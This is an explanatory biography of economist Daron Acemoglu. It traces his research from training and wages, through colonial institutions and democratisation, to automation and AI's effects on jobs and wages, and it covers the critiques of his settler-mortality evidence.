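# Daron Acemoglu: his career, and his path from the economics of institutions to artificial intelligence

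## Education and early research on wages and technology, 1967 to 2000

Daron Acemoglu (in full Kamer Daron Acemoğlu, born 3 September 1967) is a Turkish-American economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for work on how institutions form and how they affect prosperity. Institutions here are the formal and informal rules that govern political power and economic life, such as property rights, courts and the right to vote. People who follow artificial intelligence usually know him instead for his years of research on how machines affect jobs and wages. He argues that AI will help most workers only if its makers design it to make those workers more capable. Part of that argument goes back to his work in labour economics in the 1990s, when he had published little on institutions.

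### From Istanbul to MIT

Acemoglu grew up in an Armenian family in Istanbul and graduated from Galatasaray High School in 1986. The army had seized power in Turkey in 1980, days after his thirteenth birthday. According to the BBVA Foundation, a Spanish body that awards science prizes, growing up in a minority community made him sceptical of authority and led him to wonder whether the country's poverty was related to its repressive politics. He looked to economics for an answer. "Little did I know that economics didn't really deal with those questions," he told the Swiss bank UBS.

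Acemoglu's fullest account of these years is a 2010 interview in Bowmaker's *The Art and Practice of Economics Research* (2012). At school he cared about inequality and the differences between nations, and his reading gave him the impression that economists worked on these subjects. So he applied to the University of York, in England, to study economics and political science. There he found that he disliked political science and that economics was not what he had imagined, though it intrigued him enough to continue. His application for both subjects may explain why accounts of his degree differ. The University of York, in *York graduate joins elite with American research award* (2005), lists it as a BA in Economics, which he received in 1989.

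York suited Acemoglu. He remembers being the only international undergraduate, as he told the magazine Times Higher Education in *Nobelist Daron Acemoglu* (2024). When he was the only student on one course, he persuaded his tutor, Peter Lambert, to teach it anyway, and the two later wrote Acemoglu's first paper together.

MIT was Acemoglu's first choice for graduate study, but it refused him a scholarship, so he went to the London School of Economics (LSE). He received an MSc there in 1990 and a PhD in November 1992, with Kevin Roberts as his supervisor. In London he met James Robinson, who had been working on similar questions from a different angle. The LSE taught only a narrow part of political economy, the study of how politics and economic life shape each other, and the two set out to widen it.

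The thesis, *Essays in Microfoundations of Macroeconomics* (1992), was more conventional. In seven essays, Acemoglu asked whether the contracts and wage arrangements observed in actual markets can explain the broad facts of macroeconomics, such as business cycles and persistent long-term unemployment, and why those arrangements take the form they do. James Malcomson, one of the examiners, said that even the three weakest chapters were "more than sufficient for the award of a PhD". Acemoglu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) gives the subtitle as "Contracts and Economic Performance", while library records give "Contracts and Macroeconomic Performance", which is probably right because the records describe the deposited copy.

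He stayed at the LSE as a lecturer for 1992–93 and moved to MIT as an assistant professor in 1993. His CV shows that this was his second faculty post, although MIT has called it his first. He became an associate professor in 1997, gained tenure in 1998 and became a full professor in 2000. One of his papers went through four rounds of revision at the *Review of Economic Studies* over almost four years before a new editor rejected it, and his first acceptance at a top journal came more than three years after his doctorate. He told Bowmaker that before he had tenure, people warned him that he was working on too many topics and that the strategy would destroy him.

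### Why firms pay for training that workers can take elsewhere

One of those topics was job training, which Acemoglu came to through unemployment. He suspected that unemployment had a lot to do with firms' choices of technology and training. He later noticed that his papers were only nominally about unemployment, and that training was the more interesting problem.

Gary Becker set out the standard theory of training in 1964. He separated specific skills, useful only to the current employer, from general skills, which are just as useful to other employers. In a competitive labour market, rival firms will pay workers the full value of their general skills, so the current employer has to match that wage. The employer then gains nothing from paying for general training, so workers must bear the cost themselves, typically by accepting low pay while they learn.

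German firms, however, offer apprenticeships that teach general skills (outside boards examine the apprentices), and even on conservative estimates an apprentice cost a large firm over 7,500 Deutschmarks a year, net of what the apprentice produced. American temporary-help agencies taught new staff typing and computing at their own expense. To explain such cases, Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, then a colleague at MIT, looked at the firm's margin, the gap between what a worker produces and what the worker is paid, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1999).

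In an invented example, training raises a worker's output from 100 to 120 in each of three labour markets, which differ only in how the wage responds.

| Labour market (invented figures) | Wage before and after training | Firm's margin before and after | Most the firm would pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 100, then 120 | 0, then 0 | Nothing |
| Changing jobs costs every worker 20 | 80, then 100 | 20, then 20 | Nothing |
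| Wages rise less than output | 80, then 90 | 20, then 30 | 10 |

Surprisingly, the firm in the middle row will not pay for training even though it can pay its workers less than they produce, because it makes the same profit of 20 on a skilled worker as on an unskilled one. In the bottom row, training raises the firm's profit per worker by 10, so the firm will pay up to 10 for it even though the skill is fully general. Pay in that row differs less between workers than their output does, a pattern economists call wage compression.

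The algebra is short. Let f(τ) be the output of a worker with training τ, v(τ) the wage that worker could get elsewhere, and c(τ) the cost of the training. The worker has bargaining power β, between 0 and 1, and leaves with probability q. Bargaining sets the wage at v + β(f − v), so the firm's expected profit is

(1 − β)(1 − q)[f(τ) − v(τ)] − c(τ).

The firm adds training until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens where (1 − β)(1 − q)(f′ − v′) = c′. The primes mark the change from one more unit of τ. The firm invests when f′ is greater than v′, meaning that training raises output faster than it raises the outside wage. Turnover weakens this incentive. If the worker has a one-in-four chance of leaving, the expected gain in the example falls from 10 to 7.5.

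Several features of labour markets compress wages. A worker who quits may not find another job at once, and the next employer will keep part of what the worker produces, so each extra unit of skill is worth less outside the firm than inside it. Unions and minimum wages raise pay at the bottom, which narrows the gap between trained and untrained staff. Acemoglu and Pischke thought this might help explain why training differs so much between countries. In the mid-1980s an American worker at the 90th percentile of wages earned about 5.6 times as much as one at the 10th, compared with about 2.3 times in Germany. In Germany, 71.5 percent of young workers received formal training, compared with 10.2 percent of Americans in their first seven years of work. The two surveys used different methods, and Acemoglu and Pischke warned against a close comparison.

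Labour-market rules therefore appear in his work as a cause of economic behaviour well before the famous papers on colonies and democracy. But this earlier work deals with rules about pay and does not address who holds political power. He and Pischke also did not claim that compressing wages is good policy in general. Market frictions can reduce employment. Where firms compete for trainees by offering packages of pay and training, more wage compression makes firms bear a larger share of the training cost but can reduce the total amount of training.

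Acemoglu and Pischke's earlier paper *Why Do Firms Train?* (1996) traced wage compression to employers knowing more than other firms about their workers' ability. In its model, nobody knows at first how able a young worker is. The employer finds out, but other firms do not. They cannot tell a good worker who quit from a weak one whose employer wanted to be rid of them, so they offer every job-changer a low wage. The employer can then keep its good workers for less than they produce, and it profits from training that makes them more productive. The same economy could settle into either of two states. If few people quit, most job-changers are weak workers, outside offers are low, and firms train a lot. If many people quit, job-changers are better on average, outside offers are higher, and firms train little.

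To test this, Acemoglu and Pischke needed workers who had left their firms for reasons unrelated to ability, so they looked at West German apprentices who had been drafted. Apart from a check on physical fitness, the army chose conscripts almost at random. A former apprentice back from military service therefore carried no stigma for having left, and he was also free of the employer who had been underpaying him. Acemoglu and Pischke found that these men earned more than apprentices who had quit or lost their jobs, and about as much as those who had stayed with their firms, or more, even though the available measures of ability suggested that the stayers were abler. That pattern is hard to explain with a theory in which skills are simply specific to the firm.

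Clark, in *Why Do German Firms Subsidize Apprenticeship Training?*, ran separate tests on German apprentices and found no support for the idea that employers' private information leads them to subsidise training. The evidence was consistent with a simple cost of changing jobs, but Clark thought that explanation deficient too. The theoretical paper *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?* argues that wage compression makes firms more willing to pay for general training, but that they may pay without it. These findings fit the broad point, that imperfect labour markets give firms a reason to teach general skills, better than they fit the explanation based on hidden ability. The American Economic Association stressed the broad point when it honoured Acemoglu in *Daron Acemoglu, Clark Medalist 2005*, saying that he had replaced the assumption of a perfect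 labour market with something more realistic.

### Why new technology favours some workers over others

Acemoglu's other lasting result of the decade concerns the graduate premium, the extra pay that goes with a degree. In the 1970s the share of graduates in the American workforce grew fast and the premium fell, as expected when supply increases. In the 1980s the premium rose steeply, although there were more graduates than ever. Many economists attributed this to computers, which seemed to help educated workers most, but that leaves open why new technology should favour the educated. In early nineteenth-century Britain it favoured less skilled workers, and skilled artisans smashed the weaving and spinning machines that threatened their trades.

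Acemoglu's *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1998) argues that some machines are useful to graduates and others to everyone else, and that firms do research on whichever kind will earn more. He set out this theory, called directed technical change, in general form in *Directed technical change* (2002). In the theory, two opposing forces determine which kind of machine firms research.

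- The price effect favours the scarce group. When graduates are few, the goods they make are expensive, and a machine that helps to make expensive goods is worth more.
- The market-size effect favours the abundant group. An inventor pays for a design once and can then sell it to every user, so more graduates means more customers for graduates' machines.

Whether the price effect or the market size effect is stronger depends on how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in graduates' relative pay leads employers to cut the relative number of graduates they employ by 2 percent. When σ is high, extra graduates lower the price of what they make only slightly, so the price effect is weak and the market size effect is stronger.

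Write H/L for the ratio of graduates to other workers and N for the ratio of the technologies that serve them. With technology fixed, the graduate premium is proportional to

N^((σ−1)/σ) × (H/L)^(−1/σ).

The exponent on H/L is negative, so more graduates means a lower premium. Research responds over time, and in the simplest version of the model N settles in proportion to (H/L)^(σ−1). Substituting this into the first expression makes the long-run premium proportional to (H/L)^(σ−2). Technology shifts towards whichever group has grown if σ is above 1, and if σ is above 2 it shifts so far that this group has higher relative pay than it had at the start.

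As a hypothetical example, suppose graduates earn 1.50 times what other workers earn, and their relative supply rises by 20 percent. If σ is 2.5, the pay ratio first drops to about 1.39. Research then shifts toward the technology graduates use, which improves by about 31 percent relative to other workers' technology, and the ratio climbs to about 1.64. If σ is 1.5, the ratio falls to 1.33 and recovers only to 1.37.

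Acemoglu used this to suggest that a single event, the surge of graduates in the 1970s, may have caused both the fall in the premium in that decade and the rise in inequality in the next. But a well-known estimate of σ for the United States, by Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy in 1992, was about 1.4, and at that value the simple model produces a partial recovery and no overshoot. The 2002 paper shows that the threshold for an overshoot drops below 2 if past research on one kind of machine makes more research of that kind easier. How far it drops is an empirical question that is difficult to settle.

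The 2002 paper applied the same reasoning to cases other than American graduates. On this view, the machines in early factories suited unskilled labour because migration to English towns had made it plentiful. In continental Europe in the 1970s, a push for higher wages made labour expensive, which gave firms a reason to look for technology that favoured capital. In each case the direction of invention depends on incentives, so a change in incentives can change who gains from new technology.

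These models are still far from his later writing on AI. New machines make some group of workers more productive but don't take over tasks that people used to do. He was also more optimistic then. In the Richmond Fed's interview *Daron Acemoglu*, from around the time of his 2023 book on technology, he said that his early work on growth, like most economists', had started from the expectation that a growing economy would benefit everyone, including workers.

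## Research and books on institutions, 2001 to 2019

While writing about graduates' pay, Acemoglu also returned to the question that had drawn him to economics at school: why some countries are so much poorer than others. He worked on it with James Robinson, his friend from London, and with Simon Johnson of MIT's business school. They argued that political power shapes economic rules, and that these rules largely determine how rich a country becomes.

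### From settlers' deaths to present incomes

Rich countries tend to have secure property rights and courts that restrain the government, but this doesn't show which causes which. Rich countries may simply be able to afford better courts, or a third factor such as climate may affect both. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson looked for something that had changed institutions for reasons unrelated to present income. They found it in the diseases that killed Europeans in the colonies. Their argument is a chain:

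settler mortality → settlement → early institutions → present institutions → present income

Malaria and yellow fever caused about 80 percent of European deaths in the tropics. Johnson (2024) illustrated how death rates varied by destination with the example of 1,000 young European men emigrating in the early 1800s. In West Africa, about 500 would die in the first year. In the West Indies, 85 to 130 would die each year, and in Canada or the northern United States about 15, no more than at home.

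Europeans knew these odds and considered them when deciding where to settle. The Pilgrims chose North America over Guyana partly because so many people died in Guyana. In 1785 a British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, and Britain sent them to Australia instead.

Where Europeans settled in large numbers, they demanded the rights they had at home. Australia's early settlers, many of them former convicts, insisted on jury trials and elected representatives. Where few settled, colonial governments concentrated on extracting wealth. In the Belgian Congo, taxes on Africans approached 60 percent of their income in the 1920s and 1930s. Across the former colonies, the European share of the population in 1900 accounts for about half of the variation in political institutions that year.

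These institutions often outlived colonial rule because limits on government are hard to create, and a small elite that inherits an extractive state can divide the proceeds among few people. Forced labour on Guatemala's coffee estates lasted until 1945, more than a century after independence. Persistence is far from complete, however, as institutions in 1900 account for only about 20 percent of the variation in institutions in the late twentieth century.

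To get from institutions to income, the paper uses settler mortality as an instrumental variable. Such a variable must affect the suspected cause, here institutions, and must have no other route to the outcome. Economists call the ban on other routes the exclusion restriction. In equations, with y for income per head in 1995, R for a country's score from 0 to 10 on protection against expropriation, and M for settler deaths per 1,000 a year:

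log y = μ + αR + X′γ + ε

log M enters through R = ζ + β log M + X′δ + v.

X stands for other characteristics such as latitude, and ε and v represent everything the equations leave out. The exclusion restriction requires that M be unrelated to ε. The quantity of interest is α, the effect of institutions on income.

In the main sample of 64 former colonies, β is −0.61 and α is 0.94. These estimates imply that doubling settler mortality lowers the institutional score by about 0.42 points and present income by about a third, or 0.40 in logarithms. If the whole loss of income came through institutions, each extra point on the index raises log income by 0.40 divided by 0.42, or about 0.94, which multiplies income by about 2.6. The standard error of α is 0.16, which gives a wide range for this multiple, from roughly 1.9 to 3.5.

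A simple regression that doesn't address causation gives only 0.52. Acemoglu and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the crude index, since errors in measuring institutions make their effect look smaller. On the larger estimate, giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could raise its income as much as sevenfold in the long run. Chile was more than 11 times as rich as Nigeria. The best-known summary of the result, that institutions explain about three-quarters of income differences among former colonies, comes from the abstract of the 2000 working paper. The abstract of the published article mentions only "large effects".

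If malaria makes countries poor today, settler mortality could be linked to income through disease as well as through institutions. Acemoglu and his coauthors replied that adults who grew up with the diseases that killed settlers had largely become immune. Local troops in Bengal and Madras died at annual rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000, while British troops there died at 70 to 170 per 1,000. Controlling for malaria in 1994 lowered the estimated effect of institutions on income to 0.69, and leaving out Africa lowered it to 0.58, but both estimates remained statistically significant. Within Africa alone, the relationship between settler mortality and institutions was much weaker, and the effect of institutions on income was no longer significant.

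*Reversal of Fortune* (2002), by the same three economists, found that among Europe's former colonies, places that were richer in 1500 tend to be poorer today. This is evidence against the view that geography decides prosperity, since that view implies that rich places should stay rich. Income figures for 1500 do not exist for most of these places, so the paper used population density and the share of people living in towns. According to a calculation in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), an urban share five percentage points higher in 1500 goes with an income about a third lower in 1995.

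Prosperous, crowded regions had wealth for colonisers to seize and people to put to work, while sparsely populated ones had room for settlers. Countries that Europe never colonised show no such reversal. The timing also suggests that plunder is not the whole explanation, because the formerly poor colonies pulled ahead only in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when industry made secure property rights more valuable. The reversal applies to places rather than peoples, because many of the original inhabitants of colonies that are now rich did not survive colonisation.

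### The dispute over the evidence

Edward Glaeser and co-authors objected in 2004 that settlers brought their skills and education as well as their rules. If those skills made countries richer directly, the exclusion restriction fails. According to Truth on the Market's *And the 2024 Economics Nobel Goes to…* (2024), they also questioned the measures of institutions, because scores that fluctuate so much are unlikely to capture something deep and lasting. Acemoglu, Robinson and Francisco Gallego replied in 2014 that settlers' institutions had supported mass schooling. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences found the two explanations very hard to separate and advised taking the estimate "with a grain of salt".

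A different criticism concerned the death rates themselves. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders, as David Albouy pointed out in a 2012 comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. For the other 36, the original paper borrowed rates from places that it judged to have similar diseases. French expeditions in western Mali supplied the figures for six other countries, including distant Angola and Uganda. Mali's own rate, 2,940 deaths per 1,000 soldiers a year, came from a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49 percent of a force in about two months. (A rate can exceed 1,000 because the calculation assumes that new arrivals replace the dead.)

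The rates for 16 Latin American countries were no more reliable. They were based on 19 recorded deaths among bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the death rate of French soldiers fighting in Mexico in 1862–63. Albouy also objected to mixing rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who died of disease more often because they had worse food, water and shelter. The paper used campaign rates more often for poor countries with insecure property rights, which biased the data towards its hypothesis. When he dropped the borrowed rates and controlled for the source of the others, the link between mortality and institutions virtually disappeared. The instrument is useless without that link, and many of his corrected confidence intervals for the effect of institutions on income were infinite.

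In their 2012 reply, also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson complained that Albouy had thrown out almost 60 percent of the sample, although nineteenth-century doctors, armies and life insurers left plenty of information about those places. They argued that soldiers on most colonial campaigns lived much as they did at other times, and that Albouy had misclassified at least ten cases. Albouy's result also depended heavily on Gambia, which combined a very high death rate with a surprisingly good institutional score. The original finding returned, even among the countries with their own data, when they either left out Gambia or capped every death rate at 250 per 1,000, the figure that a leading Victorian authority gave for the unhealthiest places.

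In a 2011 draft of their reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, the three conceded that some of the highest death rates might be unrepresentative and called the cap a better method than the original one. The cap is reasonable, since few people would settle where a quarter or more of newcomers died each year, whatever the exact figure. But they adopted it in 2005, partly in response to an early draft of Albouy's criticism. A finding that depends on one country in a sample of 28 is also fragile, whichever side it favours.

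In 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences acknowledged that the mortality data are "sometimes sketchy" and provide only rough estimates. It considered the core results sound because they hold when the mortality rates are capped and when the African countries are removed. But removing Africa does not address the doubts about the Latin American rates, which are based on the deaths of bishops. Latin American countries make up almost half of the 36 with rates borrowed from other countries.

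Economists have not settled the matter. For *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (2026), Buchner, Rose and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in spring 2024, before the Nobel announcement, most of whom they found through citations of the papers in the dispute. After reading summaries of both sides, 51 percent leaned towards Albouy, 38 percent towards the original authors and 11 percent towards neither. The average was only 0.76 towards Albouy on a scale from −10 to 10. Respondents overwhelmingly accepted that institutions matter for development, but they divided almost evenly over whether settler mortality had shaped those institutions. They knew the original paper much better than the criticism, with average familiarity scores of 74 and 42 out of 100 in the 2025 version of the survey paper.

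The argument continued in 2026, when *The Economist* attacked the institutions research and the blog post *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me* agreed with the magazine that the mortality data were poor. DeLong (2026), in *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, reported that the economist Jón Steinsson still teaches the paper to graduate students because it is very strong and very weak.

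Albouy was already circulating his criticism when Acemoglu won the John Bates Clark Medal in 2005. At the time, the American Economic Association gave the medal every two years to an economist under 40 working in the United States. In its citation, the association praised his range, from labour economics to macroeconomics and political economy, and singled out his recent work on institutions as especially innovative.

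### Why rulers give people the vote

Rulers often refuse institutions that would make their country richer, even though the gains could compensate everyone who lost by the change and still leave the rulers with more. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to a commitment problem, in which people with power cannot make believable promises about what they will do later. For example, a dictator who promises to respect property can seize it next year, and citizens who promise a departing dictator a pension have no reason to pay once he has gone.

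In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson used this problem to explain the spread of the vote. In their model, a rich elite governs a poorer majority. The majority usually cannot organise, but a war or a slump occasionally gives it a real chance of revolution. The elite can respond with force or offer to share its wealth, but everyone knows it will stop sharing once the danger has passed. Extending the vote is more convincing because it gives the majority a say over taxes and spending even when there is no threat of revolution.

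A simplified version shows when promises fail. Suppose the elite can transfer an amount T each year, a threat of revolution arises in any year with probability q, and people value next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's. If the elite pays only when it faces a threat, then in a year of unrest its offer is worth

T × [1 + qδ/(1 − δ)].

With a vote, the majority can secure the transfer every year, which is equivalent to q = 1. The table assumes a transfer of 10, a δ of 0.9, and a revolution worth 50 to the majority.

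| What the elite offers (invented figures) | Worth to the majority | Enough to prevent a revolution? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers under threat, with threats in one year out of ten | 19 | No |
| Transfers under threat, with threats in six years out of ten | 64 | Yes |
| The vote, with transfers every year | 100 | Yes |

A majority that can threaten revolution nearly all the time may not get the vote, because the elite will have to keep paying it anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this could help explain why imperial Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. In Britain, where unrest came in bursts, Earl Grey defended the 1832 extension of the vote as a way to prevent revolution.

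In the theory, inequality gives the majority more to gain from democracy but also gives the elite more reason to fight it, so democracy should be most likely at middling levels of inequality. Very equal societies have little demand for it, and in very unequal ones, such as South Africa under apartheid, the rich prefer repression.

The evidence supports this account for many, though not all, transitions to democracy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited strong evidence that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic downturns and large popular movements. But Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), found conflict over distribution in just over half of the transitions between 1980 and 2000, and many of those took place in highly unequal countries.

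### Inclusive and extractive institutions

*Why Nations Fail* (2012) brought these ideas to a general audience. Inclusive economic institutions protect most people's property and let them choose their work and start businesses, while extractive ones let a few people take from the rest. Acemoglu and Robinson made the same distinction in politics, between systems that spread power widely under a state strong enough to enforce the law and systems that concentrate it. Each kind tends to persist because people with wealth can use it to gain power, which they then use to protect their wealth.

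The book opens in Nogales, a town divided by the border between Arizona and Mexico. Residents on both sides share a climate and much of their ancestry, but when the book was written, household income was about three times as high on the American side. Acemoglu and Robinson attributed the gap to the two sides' different governments, whose origins they traced to colonial times.

*Why Nations Fail* (2012) discusses technology chiefly as something that rulers block. In 1589 the clergyman William Lee showed Elizabeth I a machine for knitting stockings, and she refused him a patent because it would put her subjects out of work. Acemoglu and Robinson argued that rulers also fear such inventions because economic upheaval can cause them to lose power. Growth needs people who are free to replace old firms and methods, and extractive governments have good reason to stop them. The main danger in this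 account is too little innovation, while in *Power and Progress* (2023) Acemoglu and Johnson gave much more weight to workers displaced by machines.

Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who had long stressed the burdens of disease and geography, attacked the book in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012. He thought it reduced a problem with many causes to politics and confused inventing technology with adopting existing technology, which authoritarian governments in South Korea, Taiwan and China had done very successfully. Sachs had already challenged the colonial research in a 2001 comment with John McArthur. They accepted that institutions mattered but found that health and geography did too. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that this finding disappeared once they removed Britain and France, which were never colonies in the relevant sense.

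Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called the book's analysis vague and simplistic in a 2013 review. He pointed out that several Asian economies had grown fastest before their politics became inclusive. He also thought the book forced history to fit its theory, for example by attributing the decline of the Maya to institutions when the weather may have been to blame.

The book had already addressed China, the hardest case for its argument. It argued that extractive governments can produce growth for a time by moving people and money into more productive industries, as the Soviet Union did. They can also loosen economic rules while keeping political control. In the book's account, China grew after 1978 because its economic institutions became more inclusive, and it could advance quickly by adopting foreign technology. Politics still limited the economy, however, and in 2004 the authorities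 halted a large steel plant that the entrepreneur Dai Guofang was building to compete with state-owned firms, and arrested him. Acemoglu and Robinson predicted that this kind of growth would run out unless China's political institutions changed too.

The answer is coherent but hard to test, because the prediction has no date. China's annual growth did slow, from nearly 8 percent in 2012 to about 5 percent in 2024, but economies usually slow as they catch up with richer ones. Unless someone measures the institutions beforehand, the theory can also fit almost any outcome, because a dictatorship's success can be attributed to partly inclusive economic rules and its later failure to extractive politics.

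### A balance between state and society

*The Narrow Corridor* (2019) moved away from the idea that a country can simply acquire good institutions and keep them. Acemoglu and Robinson began with the epic of Gilgamesh, in which a king oppresses the city of Uruk. The gods create a rival, Enkidu, to restrain him, but the two fight and then become friends. Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that powerful people cannot be relied on to check one another, and that liberty also needs ordinary people who can organise and resist.

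The book plots the power of the state against the power of society and argues that liberty is possible only in a narrow band where the two are roughly balanced. Where the state is much stronger, as in China, it dominates its citizens. Where it is very weak, people may escape a dictator but still live under feuds or oppressive customs. Among the Tiv of Nigeria, accusations of witchcraft brought down people who were becoming too powerful, which protected equality but held back trade and enterprise.

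Inside the corridor, the state and society each grow stronger in response to the other. Acemoglu and Robinson called this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run just to stay where she is. People have more reason to watch a state that can run schools and courts, and less reason to fear its growth when they can watch it. The contest can also go wrong, as it did in Weimar Germany, where each camp came to see politics as a fight to destroy the other and the country fell out of the corridor into dictatorship.

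This theory does better than *Why Nations Fail* at explaining why a good constitution may achieve little where citizens cannot defend it. It is also less exact, because the graph has no units and it takes a good deal of judgement to decide where a country stands or how wide its corridor is.

MIT made Acemoglu an Institute Professor in July 2019, two months before the book came out. The title is the highest honour MIT gives its faculty, and usually only about a dozen active professors hold it. Institute Professors answer to the provost, the university's chief academic officer, and have no regular duties in a department, so they can choose what they teach and study.

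## The turn to automation and artificial intelligence

When MIT made Acemoglu an Institute Professor in 2019, he told its student newspaper, The Tech, that he was proudest of his research on political economy and institutions, and of his research on the direction of technology and who gains from it (*Economist Daron Acemoglu named Institute Professor*). He said his newer work on automation and robots built on this second area, which he had begun researching in the 1990s with work on wages and technology.

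Automation needed a new model because the machines in Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change help workers, while a welding robot does the welder's job itself. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that economists had treated technology as a black box, and that he had been guilty of this too for the first 15 years of his career. That judgment is harsh, since his early papers already distinguished machines used by graduates from those used by other workers.

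### A model built from tasks

Acemoglu developed the new model with Pascual Restrepo, a former doctoral student at MIT. It treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves some tasks from workers to machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement. Other inventions create tasks in which people have the advantage, which they call reinstatement. Computers, for example, took over much filing and bookkeeping but also created work for programmers.

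In the simplest version, each task receives a fixed share of spending and the amount of capital stays the same. Labour's share of national income, s, is then the share of tasks that people do. With output Y and L workers, the average wage is

w = s × Y / L.

Automation raises output, Y, because firms adopt machines that are cheaper than people, but it lowers labour's share of output, s. If machines take over a small fraction a of all tasks and do them at a fraction c of the human cost, output rises by about a × ln(1/c) and labour's share falls by a fraction a/s, so the wage rises only if ln(1/c) is greater than 1/s. When people do 60 percent of tasks, the wage rises only if the machines cost less than about a fifth as much as the workers they replace.

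| Invented example with 100 tasks | Labour's share | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Machines take three tasks and do them 10% more cheaply | 57% | 100.3 | 95.3 |
| Machines take three tasks and do them 90% more cheaply | 57% | 107.2 | 101.8 |
| Machines take three tasks 10% more cheaply, and people gain three new ones | 60% | At least 100.3 | At least 100.3 |

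The second row shows why Acemoglu worries less about highly productive machines than about mediocre ones, which he and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies. A self-checkout till that barely saves the shop money still replaces the cashier, and the gain to the economy is too small to create much demand for the cashier's work elsewhere. If firms add capital over time, wages do better than in the table, but labour's share of income still falls.

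Fortune (2026) quoted Acemoglu as saying that redirecting technology had been his "bugbear for almost two decades". He thinks redirection is possible because, in the task model, the balance between displacement and reinstatement depends partly on firms' choices. He told Cowen that when Japanese, South Korean and some German carmakers brought in robots, they also redesigned jobs to include new tasks, while American companies did not. He also attributed much of the growth in American wages after the Second World War to new tasks. He admitted that he and Restrepo had lacked good measures of them, and pointed to better data from David Autor, a labour economist at MIT.

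Automation can also be a useful response to a shortage of workers. In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu, Autor and two co-authors found that when young people become scarce, innovation responds and income per head rises. Acemoglu said the results surprised him and made him less worried about falling birth rates, but he accepted that no past decline was as large as the one now under way in China.

### What robots did to jobs and wages

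Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the model in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and followed them from 1990 to 2007. They estimated how exposed each zone's workers were to industrial robots from the zone's mix of industries and how fast firms in each industry had adopted robots. Exposure was high in zones full of car factories and low in those that depended on offices or farms.

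A simple comparison could mislead, because an American industry might buy robots when it was already in trouble. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in the same industries in five European countries as an instrumental variable, reasoning that European purchases reflect advances in robotics rather than the troubles of American firms. They also checked that the exposed zones had not been falling behind before 1990.

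Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. American firms added about that many robots over the period, which implies a loss of about 400,000 jobs. The effects within an exposed zone were roughly twice as large, at 0.39 percentage points and 0.77 percent, because other areas gain from the cheaper goods that robots make. The local figures come fairly directly from the data, but the national ones are less certain because they also depend on a model of trade between zones.

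Four hundred thousand jobs is a small number in an economy the size of America's, but Acemoglu and Restrepo made a larger claim in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), which covered all kinds of automation from 1980 to 2016. They sorted workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age and other characteristics. They then calculated how many of each group's tasks machines had taken over, based on the group's concentration in routine work in industries that were automating quickly. Groups that lost more tasks had worse wage growth, and these task losses accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure. The relationship held after they controlled for weaker unions and firms' market power. Their model also implies only modest productivity gains, which is consistent with so-so automation.

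Cowen was not convinced that any of this makes a case against automation. He said that wages in the United States are very high, and that labour's share of income has only fallen from 62 to 60 percent when pay in company stock is counted. He also cited a study of France that found no harm to labour's share. Acemoglu replied that the evidence from firms and industries is clear, but that national figures also reflect other changes, including the growth of firms like Walmart. He said he is not against automation but thinks it cannot support widespread prosperity without new tasks.

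### Who chooses the technology

The task model shows what happens when firms automate too much, but does little to explain why they would. *Power and Progress* (2023), which Acemoglu wrote with Simon Johnson, offers a political explanation. Acemoglu and Johnson reject the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. They argue that workers gain only if a technology makes their labour more valuable to employers and they have enough bargaining power to claim part of the proceeds. In their account, people with power choose technologies that suit them, so the direction of invention depends on who has power as well as on prices and markets.

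In early industrial Britain, for example, factory owners mechanised spinning and weaving while workers' pay hardly rose for decades. Later in the nineteenth century, railways and new industries created new kinds of jobs, and unions and the wider franchise gave workers more influence. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, greatly increased the demand for labour on American plantations, but the workers were enslaved and the owners took the gains. *The Economist* later criticised the book for linking the gin to slavery. The example does little to support a case against automation, since the gin created work in the fields, but it does show that demand for labour is not enough to benefit workers who have no rights.

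The book also treats the ability to set the agenda as a form of power. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that technology leaders persuade politicians and the public to share their vision of progress, which for AI is machines that match or replace people. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, called this account of power and persuasion the book's most interesting contribution by far.

Acemoglu explicitly linked his research on institutions to his research on technology in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, an interview with Lichtenberg (2026). He argued that the largest AI companies fit the pattern of extractive institutions because they have concentrated ownership, influence their regulators and make money by extracting data and attention.

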